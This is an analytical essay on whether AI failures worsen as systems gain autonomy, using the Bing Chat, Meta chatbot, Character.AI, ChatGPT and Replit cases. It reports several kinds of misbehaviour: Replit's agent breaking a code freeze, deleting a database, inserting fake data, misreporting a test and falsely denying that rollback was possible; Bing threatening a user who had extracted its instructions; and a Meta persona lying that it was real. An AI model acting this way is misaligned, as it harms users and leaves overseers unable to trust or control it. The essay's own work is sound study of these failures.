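# Are failures of deployed AI systems becoming more severe as the systems act more autonomously?

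## What it means for failures to become more severe with autonomy

AI systems in everyday use sometimes do things that nobody asked for, or that their users had forbidden, with no attacker involved. In a famous example from February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sent journalists declarations of love and hostile accusations. In another, from July 2025, a coding tool from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database (the live data his business ran on) during a freeze on all changes. The founder found out only after the data was deleted, whereas Bing's users could end the conversation by closing the window.

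Failures may get worse as AI systems act more on their own, but two famous cases cannot establish that. The idea also combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

### From chatbots to agents

A chatbot answers messages. Nearly all recent chatbots run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce more text. Even when a chatbot is wrong, it only produces text, which a person then believes, ignores or acts on.

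*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a certain command. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it.

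That cycle can run without a person. Autonomy means how much the system does between points of human involvement, and whoever deploys the system has a large say in where those points fall. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels by the role left to the user and illustrates them with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

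| Level | User's role | How the report gets written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests search queries and summarizes on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent divide the tasks, and the user can take over any of them |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent stops only when it needs something like a password or a sign-off |
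| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report; the user can read the logs or press an off-switch |

The same model can run at any of these levels. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 publicly documented incidents, describes a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. The agent bought a dozen for about $31. If it had only been able to report, the same request would have produced a list.

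Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, which depends largely on the tools a system can use. An agent that runs unattended all day with only a calculator has high autonomy but can do very little harm. An incident that seems to result from a system's autonomy may therefore be due to the permissions it was given.

Autonomy is hard to measure in real use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so a looser setting did not simply mean less supervision.

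Incident records use coarser scales, which differ from one another. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* sort incidents into three levels. Level 1 is the *most* autonomous, with no human watching at the time. Wang and colleagues use two bands, low and high. They acknowledge that this loses information, because the high band includes both users who approve a plan in advance and users who only read a summary afterwards, though only those who approve in advance could have stopped the plan.

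### What severity measures

Severity is how bad the consequences of a single incident are, regardless of how often incidents happen or how much press coverage they get. Wang and colleagues warn that the public record may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language journalism, and that failures companies catch internally rarely enter it.

Within one kind of harm, severity can be a number. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, measures it on a scale such as currency, hours of outage or persons affected. There is no agreed way to convert between these units, so comparing a lost database with a libel takes judgment. Two properties help with the comparison. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the effects, and how difficult or expensive that would be. Reach is who bears the effects, from the user alone to people who never touched the system. Neither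 has to match the size of the loss. In one of Wang and colleagues' cases, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not restore the place. The loss was tiny, but it was irreversible and fell on a stranger. When a company deletes a huge database and restores it from last night's backup, the deletion is large but reversible, and it mainly affects the company itself.

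It also matters whether the harm took place. The definition behind the CSETv1 charts requires that an entity experienced harm directly linked to an AI system's behavior. A demonstration that an agent could have wiped a server shows a risk, and counting such demonstrations alongside realized harms would make almost any trend look steeper.

A severity scale that adds points for autonomy cannot show whether failures become more severe with autonomy, because it will rate autonomous failures as more severe whatever the facts are. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), for example, rates failures by scope, reversibility, detectability and the degree of autonomy at the point of failure. Its ratings are explicitly illustrative, and the scale is reasonable for deciding what to worry about.

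### Harm as a product of three quantities

Severity is one factor in total harm. The relation is an identity, true by definition:

**expected harm in a period = exposure × failures per unit of exposure × average severity per failure**

Exposure is the amount of use, measured in conversations, agent runs or single actions. *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (Nilsson, 2004) describes road safety by exposure, risk and consequence, so a rise in deaths might come from more driving, more crashes per kilometre or deadlier crashes.

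Some invented numbers show why the factors need to stay apart.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 500 |
| Average severity | $500 | $500 |
| Total harm | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Harm per run | 5 cents | 2.5 cents |

Total harm has grown fivefold. The systems fail half as often, each failure costs what it did before, and an individual user is safer.

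The headlines would probably get worse too. Suppose the $500 average comes from one failure in 200 costing $50,000 and the rest costing about $250 each. The chance of at least one $50,000 loss is then about 39% in year one and 92% in year two, even though the distribution of losses per failure is the same. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes the same point about the word "probability", noting that the chance of one interaction causing harm is usually low, but the chance of at least one doing so during a year is much higher.

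The answer can also depend on whether failures are counted per action or per run. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats the danger as a hazard attached to each step an agent takes, which accumulates over a longer run. If every action carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful error, a run of 10 actions goes wrong about 1% of the time and a run of 500 actions about 39% of the time, even though the rate per action is the same. Neither rate measures how severe the failures are.

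Anesthesia is a real case in which the factors moved in different directions. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on insuring AI agents, deaths under anesthesia fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% to 32% of malpractice claims. Yet the average payment per paid claim rose, so someone who looked only at payments would have concluded that anesthesia was becoming more dangerous.

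There is a further complication, about failures that do no harm. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss per decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

where F is a failure, H is harm, S is severity and A is the level of automation. The middle term is the chance that a failure turns into harm, and in their model automation acts only there. Suppose they are right. Average severity across *all* failures then rises with automation, because people catch fewer errors in time. But a database that lists only harmful incidents would show the same average severity as before, and simply more entries. Whether this counts as "more severe" or "more frequent" depends on whether anybody logged the near misses.

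Their assumption that severity stays fixed looks doubtful, even in their own example. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff halted it. Srivastava and Sah model tighter oversight, including a switch that halts trading after five minutes, as a lower chance of harm. But a quick halt mostly reduces the size of the loss. If the losses had built up evenly, five minutes of trading would have lost about $49 million. *R-BED* lets every term, including severity, depend on how the system is set up, which seems the better default.

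### Four claims inside one question

"Failures are getting more severe as systems become more autonomous" can mean any of these:

1. The worst incident is getting worse. A handful of well-documented cases can support this, but it can be true merely because use has grown, as in the invented example.
2. The typical incident is getting worse. This needs a fair sample of ordinary failures, including boring ones.
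3. Harm per unit of use is growing. This needs a denominator, and the companies that run the systems hold most of the data on use.
4. Autonomy is the cause, as opposed to wider use or fuller reporting. This needs a comparison of systems that differ in autonomy and as little else as possible.

In the invented example, the worst incident probably gets worse, the typical one stays the same and harm per run falls. Evidence for one of these changes therefore doesn't establish the others. The gap between the worst and typical incidents could grow especially wide for agents, because their loss distribution may become heavy-tailed, with rare, very large losses making up most of the expected total. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* raises that possibility as a threat to insurability. Heavy tails would also make average severity hard to estimate, because an average over a few dozen incidents would depend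 mainly on whether the sample included a very large loss.

The claim that autonomy causes more severe failures is the hardest to establish. Wang and colleagues point out that their high-autonomy incidents come mostly from the later years of their 2016–2026 corpus. So comparing them with low-autonomy incidents partly means comparing new products with old ones.

### Why autonomy might raise severity, and why it might not

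The simplest reason to expect more autonomous systems to fail more severely is that they carry out actions themselves, so a mistake can do damage without anyone first relying on a wrong answer. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on running computer networks with language models, states "autonomy raises failure severity" as a design rule. Failures at low autonomy mostly lead to wasted time and bad advice, while those at high autonomy lead to unsafe changes and delayed rollback. This is an engineering rule of thumb that isn't based on measurements, and the paper recommends strengthening gates and rollback as autonomy rises.

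A second mechanism is delay. A more autonomous system takes more steps before a person checks its work, so an early mistake can cause later ones. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which a failure was visible but there was no real chance to stop it, and 54 of them were high-autonomy. They decline to infer prevalence from such counts, and the link with autonomy comes partly from how the incidents were coded, since a user who is not present at each step has fewer chances to intervene.

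Wider permissions also affect how severe a failure can be, though strictly they are a matter of agency rather than autonomy. Agency and autonomy tend to increase together, because an agent that must stop and ask for every password is not very useful unattended. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* uses the term "blast radius" for the records, accounts or money an action can reach, including through dormant permissions that nobody meant the agent to use.

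However, more capable models make fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures are evidence of how often things go wrong among expert users at the company that built the product. They don't show whether the remaining failures are more severe, which they might be if people stop watching a tool that usually works.

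Operators also add safeguards. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers had built around the model. Still, 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and a single irreversible action can be enough to cause a disaster.

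People may also give AI systems autonomy mainly where little is at stake. The most autonomous clusters of activity in Anthropic's data included meeting reminders and system health checks, with average risk scores below 2 out of 10. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk but only 3.2 for autonomy. If that pattern is general, a raw comparison of failures at different levels of autonomy will understate any effect of autonomy on severity, because people still supervise the dangerous jobs.

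Low autonomy also doesn't limit how severe a harm can be. Wang and colleagues' low-autonomy incidents include a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of attachment to a companion chatbot, which is worse than any deleted database. Whether the chatbot caused the death was the subject of a lawsuit, but anyone claiming that the worst failures now come from agents has to account for such cases.

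### Tolerated failure

A tolerated failure is a known failure after which the system stays in service, with or without new safeguards. Toleration can be sensible, as when an operator fixes the fault and carries on. Normalization of deviance is narrower and more worrying. It happens when an organization comes to treat departures from its own standards as acceptable because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. As Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts, engineers kept patching a known problem with the rubber seals in the boosters, the shuttle kept returning safely, and NASA came to see the flaw as an acceptable risk. Vaughan had expected to find managers breaking the rules, but found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedure. Barkett, Graham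 and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies and list "false assurance from prior success" among its mechanisms, alongside production pressure, poor flow of safety information and weakening outside oversight. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger on companies that skip human oversight because "it worked last time". If that is common, toleration itself increases autonomy, because companies treat each uneventful month as a reason to remove another approval step without anyone having shown that it is safe. Showing that a company has normalized deviance, however, takes evidence that its own standard moved, not just that it kept a product on sale after a bad failure.

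## Bing Chat in February 2023 and the harm done by words

Bing's hostile replies were the most famous chatbot failure of 2023 and did very little damage, so they are the natural starting point for an account of worsening failures. But other chatbots that could only talk have since played a part, proven or alleged, in the events leading up to several deaths.

### The launch and the replies

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot that ran on an OpenAI language model. Microsoft (2023) called it a "copilot for the web". The company let people in from a waitlist, and a week later it had testers in more than 169 countries.

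*Bing* (Willison, 2023) collects some of the strangest early conversations with the chatbot. In one, from February 12, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing replied that the film had not come out yet because the year was 2022. When the user said their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone might have a virus. It later called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and asked for an apology, with a button for admitting the mistake. Willison had only the user's screenshots as evidence but thought them genuine because they matched so many other reports.

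Bing's reply to Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, read more like a threat. In a playful attack, he had earlier posed as an OpenAI developer and got Bing to print the confidential instructions that governed its behavior. He later asked Bing a leading question about whether protecting its rules was more important than not harming him. Bing searched the web for his name, found his posts about the instructions and replied that the rules were more important. It added that it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again.

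*Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (NPR, via WHYY, 2023) describes similar experiences among journalists. Bing complained to Matt O'Brien, a technology reporter at the Associated Press, about press coverage of its mistakes, then insulted his looks and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. With Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal codename, declared its love for him and told him that he did not really love his spouse. When Roose tried to change the subject to buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice about rakes and then declared its love again.

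### Microsoft's explanation and the cap

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft traced the trouble to chats of 15 or more questions. It said that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to reflect the user's tone. Both explanations are plausible because a language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, including any quarrel that has already started.

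On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the old conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said that about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. A spokesperson had told Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, that 90% had fewer than 15. The share of chats long enough to cause the problem was therefore between 1% and 10%, depending on whether "messages" included Bing's own. Microsoft's assurance that most testers would never see the problem might suggest that long chats were rarer than this, though most of them presumably stayed friendly.

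Conversation length doesn't explain every case, either. Bing's leaked instructions limited the introduction "This is Bing" to the beginning of a conversation, and the reply to von Hagen opens with those words. If Bing was following its instructions, the threat came in the first turn, and a five-turn cap would not have prevented it.

Microsoft began loosening the cap within days. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the company first raised it to six turns a session and 60 a day. The daily limit rose to 100 on February 24, and on March 8 the limits rose to 10 turns a session and 120 a day, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported on March 31 that users had 20 turns a session and 200 a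 day, four times the original limits. Microsoft later dropped the waitlist as well.

Microsoft kept Bing Chat running throughout. In 2016 it had withdrawn an earlier chatbot, Tay, within days of launch, after Tay posted racist messages on Twitter. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, told NPR that the company did not regret releasing Bing Chat, and he described the bad conversations as a handful of examples among a million testers. That comparison sets published or reported conversations against the number of people with access, so it doesn't give a failure rate. A failure rate would include unreported cases, which would raise the figure, and would divide by conversations instead of testers, which would lower it.

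Bing was therefore a tolerated failure, and Microsoft later relaxed the safeguard it had added. It is harder to say whether the company was also normalizing deviance. A careful company would raise a limit in small steps and watch the results, but a company that had stopped worrying might do the same. An outsider would need the rate of hostile replies at each step to tell which was happening. Mehdi cited steady engineering progress when he announced the March 8 increase, but he did not give that rate.

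### Complaints from before the launch

Mehdi also argued that a company can find problems like these only by testing with real customers. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

But Microsoft had already been testing with real customers. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum on November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had become rude after a comparison with another robot. When Gupta mentioned possibly reporting it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature under that codename in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Mollman could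 not independently verify the replies, and Microsoft did not comment on them.

If the complaint was genuine, public testing had revealed this kind of failure before the launch, which weakens the defense that only a launch could reveal it. The complaint doesn't show that anyone who decided on the launch knew about the failure. Ben Schmidt, who found the complaint, noted that the Microsoft representative handling it seemed to have no idea what was going on. That suggests poor communication of safety information more than a decision to accept the risk.

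### Why closing the window was enough

Bing could search the web and write text. According to its leaked instructions, "its action is limited to the chat box", and testers were still asking Microsoft to add features such as booking flights and sending email. When Bing replied that it would report von Hagen to the authorities, it apparently had no way to do so. It also acted only in response to a user's message, which makes the user the operator in Feng and colleagues' levels of autonomy.

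A new session also started without the old conversation, so closing the window removed the text that kept the quarrel going and the only channel through which Bing could affect the user. The remaining harm was distress. O'Brien was "deeply unsettled" and Roose could not sleep that night. These harms were real, but they were small and temporary, and they fell on people who had chosen to test the product.

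False answers can do harm after the conversation ends. The researcher Dmitri Brereton found many invented figures in the summary of the clothing company Gap's financial results that Bing gave in Microsoft's launch demonstration. Anyone who believed those figures would still have believed them after closing the window. Closing the window also protects only users who want to close it. O'Brien and Roose were reporters who knew what they were talking to, and the chatbot was unpleasant or embarrassing to talk to. A lonely or confused person may enjoy talking to a chatbot and not want to stop, so it could do more harm even with no more tools than Bing had.

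### A man who set out to meet a chatbot

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to visit a woman who was in fact "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta itself had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the case for Reuters from interviews and the chat transcript, which the family supplied. The whole conversation was about a thousand words long.

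Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently begun having bouts of confusion. He told the chatbot about the stroke. The chatbot professed romantic feelings and proposed meeting in person. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it said it was, and it then gave him a New York street address and a door code.

His wife suspected that someone was luring him to the city to rob him. She and their daughter tried to talk him out of going, and she hid his phone. The police said they could not stop him. On the evening of March 25 he hurried off to catch a train, fell near a parking lot and injured his head and neck. He died three days later. The death certificate lists blunt force injuries of the neck as the cause.

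The transcript is strong evidence that the chatbot claimed to be real and issued the invitation. He would not have made the trip without the invitation, since the friend and the apartment were both invented. His fall was an accident that could have happened on any hurried walk in the dark, so it is much clearer that the chatbot caused the trip than that it caused his death. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) goes further and says that the chatbot's conduct led directly to his death. Meta declined to comment on the death, and Horwitz mentions no lawsuit over it.

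This may not have been a malfunction. Wongbandue never asked for a romance, and the chatbot answered falsely when he asked for the truth. But Meta's internal standards for chatbots, which the company acknowledged as authentic, did not restrict bots from claiming to be real people or proposing a meeting.

Meta displayed "AI" in small type under the persona's name, next to a blue check mark. A notice at the top of the chat also stated that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. After Reuters asked about its standards, Meta removed passages allowing romantic conversations with children but kept those allowing romantic role-play with adults. Four months after the death, Big sis Billie was still suggesting dates to a Reuters reporter, this time at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

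### The death of Sewell Setzer III

The 14-year-old in Wang and colleagues' corpus was Sewell Setzer III, of Florida, who died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking to a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate fictional or famous characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

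According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), Garcia alleged that her son felt he had fallen in love with the chatbot, and that the company neither alerted her nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. She also alleged that the chatbot had cultivated a sexually exploitative relationship with him, and that the company knew its product would harm minors. His death and his use of the app are established, but the claim that the chatbot caused or encouraged his suicide remains an allegation. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health, which could mean either that the chatbot made him worse or that he was already unwell when he turned to it.

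No court has decided whether Character.AI's chatbot caused the death. Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders in 2024, argued that it was a separate company with no responsibility for the death. The judge rejected that argument and let the claim against Google go ahead, without deciding whether Google was liable, as Infobae's *Disney pagará USD 20 millones a Character.AI por una licencia* (2026) recounts. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle Garcia's suit, along with four other families' cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the court dismissed Garcia's suit before any trial.

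### Where the other cases stand

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). When it filed, 46 states and territories were investigating it, and private suits were still open. Five days earlier, Kentucky's attorney general had filed an unredacted version of a lawsuit with examples of chatbots encouraging users to starve or cut themselves. The circumstances of those chats are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. One example, though, comes from an email a user sent to the company's help center in March 2025, so on the state's account the company had received at least one direct complaint.

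The app is likely to keep running after the company is gone. On December 2, the company named a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, as the winning bidder for the platform and expected the platform to keep running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). In a separate deal, Disney is to pay $20 million, mainly for a license to the technology, and the lawsuits stay with Character.AI. A judge still has to approve both deals. On December 3, the state attorneys general who oppose them asked for a seven-day delay of the following week's hearing (Geoghegan, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy, which may matter more to people with open claims against it than any eventual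 ruling on what chatbots can cause.

OpenAI faces a growing number of lawsuits over ChatGPT. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists several, including one by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and attributes his death to his misuse of the product. Another suit concerns a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. If the plaintiffs are right that ChatGPT encouraged him, a text-only system contributed to the death of someone who was not using it.

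The lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, makes a narrower claim. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for stopping her medication over about 25 days and advised her to keep it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The claim that she followed specific bad advice is easier to test than a claim about months of emotional influence. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when the report appeared. In October 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against the company, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

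All of the suicide cases call for caution because Character.AI has more than 20 million monthly users and ChatGPT has many times that number. Among so many people, some would die by suicide in any given year even if chatbots had no effect on them. A death after heavy use is therefore weak evidence by itself that the chatbot contributed, and the argument has to rest on what the chatbot wrote and whether the person acted on it. The number of lawsuits is also weak evidence of how common such harm is, for the same reason that a handful of Bing transcripts was.

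### What this does to the 2023 baseline

Low autonomy is supposed to limit harm because, as in Srivastava and Sah's model, somebody can catch a failure in time. Keeping a human in the loop works when that person checks the output, but it protects very little when the system has misled them. Wongbandue did check whether the chatbot was real, but he asked only the chatbot. His family knew better and could not stop him.

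The public record of 2023 was also bound to make the systems look milder than they were. Bing's replies spread within days because reporters and enthusiasts received them and shared screenshots. Private conversations come to light much more slowly. Garcia sued eight months after her son's death, and Wongbandue's story took nearly five months to appear. Both products existed in some form in 2023, when Character.AI reached a valuation of $1 billion and Meta introduced the first version of Billie in the fall. Setzer's attachment had lasted for months by February 2024, so part of it very probably dates from 2023.

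The famous chatbot failures of 2023 were mild, so a comparison that starts from them will show severity rising almost whatever comes next, partly because of the starting point. If even one of the contested deaths is attributable to a chatbot, systems that could only talk had already contributed to the most severe and least reversible kind of harm. An agent can still do worse by harming more people, or by harming them faster and without needing anyone to believe what it says.

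## Replit's coding agent deletes a production database, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin tried out Replit's coding agent, which, unlike Bing Chat, could run commands. One command wiped the live data of an app he was building. He got the data back about a day later, though some accounts leave this out or contradict it.

### Nine days of vibe coding

Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. Replit sells an online service for writing and running programs, including a coding agent. Many customers use it for "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code. The Stack reported that Lemkin's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

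Most of the evidence comes from Lemkin, who posted about the trial on X as it happened. Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* reports that he started on July 11 and aimed to build a working app in 30 days. The app was a front end (the part users see) for a database of business contacts, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

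Gil writes that by the fourth day the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own to fix bugs. It had also produced fake reports, put invented people into the database and written a fake algorithm that made the app look as if it worked. In a later video, Lemkin described 4,000 records full of fictional people.

He kept using Replit anyway. On July 17 he called it "the most addictive app I've ever used" and reported running up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days. Then he complained that the agent had spent a whole day covering up bugs with fake data and had misreported a unit test, an automatic check on one piece of a program. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates that complaint to July 17, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates it to July 18.

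By then Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a program. Fortune calls it a "code and action freeze", which should have ruled out changes to the data too. He returned to the project to find the data gone, and on July 18 he posted that Replit had deleted the entire database during the freeze. *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, an account from his company, SaaStr, puts the loss at records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

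It is unclear which command deleted the database. Gil mentions an "unauthorized command" without naming it, and The Stack notes that Lemkin did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. On July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked. He went back to building, tried to impose another freeze on July 20, and complained that the agent broke it within seconds.

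Lemkin also said he had told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS". SaaStr presents these as warnings about the freeze, but The Register quotes the remark from the video about the fictional people, so he may have been repeating a different instruction.

### Why the freeze failed and the rollback worked

Software companies normally keep customers' records in a production database and have programmers work on a separate development database that holds test data, so a mistake in development does little harm. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both purposes. Lemkin's company has written that it never imagined this, and has asked whether that was its own fault.

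The freeze was also only an instruction that Lemkin typed into the conversation. The model would usually follow such an instruction, but no software blocked commands that broke it. SaaStr believes nobody could have enforced a real freeze on Replit.

*Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes a rollback feature that Replit launched in May, two months before the deletion. Each time the agent or the user saved a checkpoint, Replit recorded the state of the database as well as the code. Neon, the company that ran the databases, kept a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days. To restore an app, Replit requested the database from Neon as it stood at a given moment and replaced the current version with it.

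Replit's quick-start guide also listed database changes among the things that a rollback reverses. The Stack pointed this out and suggested that Lemkin had not read the guide. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, acknowledged that the agent lacked access to the proper internal documentation, so it may not have had the relevant documents either. A model with no information about a feature can easily give a confident, wrong answer about it, so a cover-up isn't needed to explain the agent's false statement.

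### Three different losses

Lemkin initially lost every record in the database. If severity were measured by that loss, the incident would be serious for a small business, though The Stack doubted that "production" was the right word for what it called a pet project.

The rollback restored the records, and SFist reports that Replit confirmed this. Lemkin still went about a day without the data, spent time on recovery, and was under a good deal of stress. A rollback also discards any work done after the checkpoint, but Lemkin did not report losing any. Masad promised him a refund. The harm fell on Lemkin and his company, and none of these accounts describes any effect on the executives listed in the database.

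If Gil is right that the agent had been overwriting real entries with fake ones days earlier, rolling the database back to the hour before the deletion would have restored the fake entries too. Nobody seems to have reported how many there were.

The third quantity is what Lemkin would have lost without a backup. The records would have been gone for good unless SaaStr had the contacts elsewhere, in which case the loss would have been the cost of loading and cleaning them again. The accounts give no basis for putting a dollar figure on this risk.

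Lemkin could more realistically have lost the data for good by believing the agent's false answer about recovery than through a missing backup. If Neon's usual seven days applied, the history that made the rollback possible would have expired on about July 25, so believing the agent for a week could have lost him the data. SaaStr writes that the false answer "nearly prevented data recovery", and Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged it. Vanlightly similarly notes that Lemkin recovered his data by going against the agent's advice. The false answer may therefore have been the most dangerous thing the agent produced, and a chatbot could have given it too.

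Public records have confused these quantities. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry, classes the event as an incident partly because of "permanent data loss". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the agent deleted the database "without warning or rollback". The OECD entry also says the agent invented data to hide the deletion, whereas Gil and The Register both report that the invented data came before it. Anyone who coded the case's severity from the OECD entry would record an irreversible loss that did not occur.

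### The agent's "confession"

Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, and screenshots of its replies were widely quoted. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty and had run commands without permission. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and added, "I destroyed months of work in seconds."

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it ran the command. Like Bing's replies, a language model's explanation of an earlier action comes from the conversation so far, not from a record of the computation that produced the action. By then, the conversation included the user's angry messages and the loss of the database. Human writing contains many accounts of people who break something important, apologize and say they panicked, so a model trained on that writing will tend to produce the same kind of reply whether or not anything like panic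 occurred.

The model can still be right about *what* happened, because the commands and their results are usually part of the conversation it reads. Programmers disagreed about the value of a model's explanations of its own actions in a Hacker News thread about a similar case, which frontpage reproduces. One thought the explanations had no predictive value. Another found them useful for quickly searching a long transcript for mistakes. A third suggested giving the model a fake transcript of things it never did and asking why it did them, expecting it to supply reasons. These are forum comments, not experiments, but the test is easy to run.

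Parts of the Replit agent's confession also look wrong given the other evidence. The agent was mistaken about the rollback, and Lemkin had been building with it for nine days, so "months of work" could only refer to the contact data, if anything. This makes it hard to trust the part of the confession that nobody can check.

Replit's logs would be much better evidence. They could show which command ran, whether a query really had come back empty just before it, and whether the model's input at that moment still included Lemkin's freeze instruction. The instruction might have been missing because a model can take in only a limited amount of text, and software that manages a long project may shorten or drop the older parts. Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", which would need to draw on such records.

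### What Replit changed

On July 20, Masad wrote publicly that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and that Replit had worked through the weekend to begin automatically separating development databases from production ones. He also said the company was working on a planning-only mode that would let users discuss a project with the agent without risking their code.

The separation between development and production was in beta testing within days, and Replit (2025) released its Plan mode in September. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent now reads production data through a read-only copy. This is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction, because an agent that ignores its instructions still can't delete records through a read-only connection.

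Plan mode offers less protection. It works only while the user stays in it, and the user has to leave it for the agent to build anything. SaaStr welcomed it as a way to keep asking questions during a code freeze but doubted that it would enforce one.

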